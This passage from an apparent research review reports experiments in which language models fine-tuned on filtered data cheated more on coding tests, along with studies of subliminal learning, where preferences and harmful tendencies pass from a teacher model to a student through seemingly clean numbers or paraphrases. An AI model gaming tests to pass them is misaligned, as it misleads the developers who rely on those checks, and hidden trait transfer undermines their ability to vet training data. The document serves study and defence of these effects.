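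4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original, even though every answer in its training data was honest. Leaving the instruction in the training prompts reduced cheating.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong tests but then wrote a correct function. The filter checked only the final code, so training also reinforced reasoning about how to get past the tests.

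Azarbal and colleagues then trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot before training. But in every model, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in. One reader suggested that fine-tuning changed the models' reasoning more than their answers, and that the answers then followed the reasoning. If so, a model that already reasons about cheating would have little left to learn about it from the training data, and the honest answers would have the larger effect.

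One reader of the post suspected that the filter had removed the problems where a model tends to cheat, leaving those where it talks about cheating but doesn't do it. Azarbal replied that, with ten samples per problem, they could often find an honest answer even to problems with high cheating rates. Another reader doubted the LLM judge, but the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Several asked for a version trained on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of the explanation. Azarbal agreed that it would be informative.

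The evidence comes from one coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and Azarbal and colleagues don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. But developers who filter synthetic data could easily create similar conditions. Suppose the restating developer tells the writing model to aim for a high similarity score, removes every near-copy, and trains on the rest without that instruction. The remaining restatements may still reflect the instruction in ways the filter doesn't check.

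Azarbal and others later used the effect in a remedy called recontextualization. They generate answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers paired with more permissive prompts.

### Subliminal learning

In the coding experiment, a person could find the cause by reading the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case where this seems impossible, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any output that contained more than numbers and separators. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) puts the share removed at 23% to 38% of the data. They trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies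 passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) repeated the experiment with paraphrases, so their setup is very close to the restating task. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love an animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. An LLM judge scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and they kept only those above 0.95. Further filters removed words related to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases it checked.

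The students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases. The comparison is with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had no such instruction.

| Animal | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The effect persisted even when the sentences insulted the animal. When a teacher that favored dolphins faithfully paraphrased anti-dolphin sentences, a student trained on the paraphrases still preferred dolphins by an extra 18.1 points. Gisler and colleagues didn't have people check that the paraphrases were faithful and can't rule out subtle differences in meaning, but the two judges found very few.

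Researchers disagree about the cause. One hypothesis is that the model's words are entangled, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Another is that the effect comes from the few tokens where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training removed the effect in number sequences.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on a particular training method. LoRA leaves the model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices,

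$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can have, and $\alpha$ sets its size. In the tested models, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent when all the weights were trained.

The effect also depended on whether the test prompt began with the same standard instructions as the training examples. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour.

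The effect is fragile but can still be harmful, because LoRA is common and developers often use the same instructions in training and deployment. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also mentions a study that found the effect only with low-rank training, but the paper considers this part of the mechanism rather than an artifact. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026) reported the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks and presented a method for detecting and preventing the transfer without harming task performance.

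Selection can introduce a trait that the data's authors never had. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes preference pairs that were selected by a score from an ordinary collection. The pairs looked unrelated to the trait, but training on them produced it, including in models from other families. Training on a random subset of the same collection had less effect, so the trait must have come from how the pairs were chosen.

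A random-sample control can reveal a trait that comes from selection, but not one that comes from the teacher, because the same teacher wrote both the selected and the random examples. Gisler and colleagues could measure the teacher's influence because they had a second set of paraphrases from a neutral teacher. They suggest keeping a record of which model wrote the training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.
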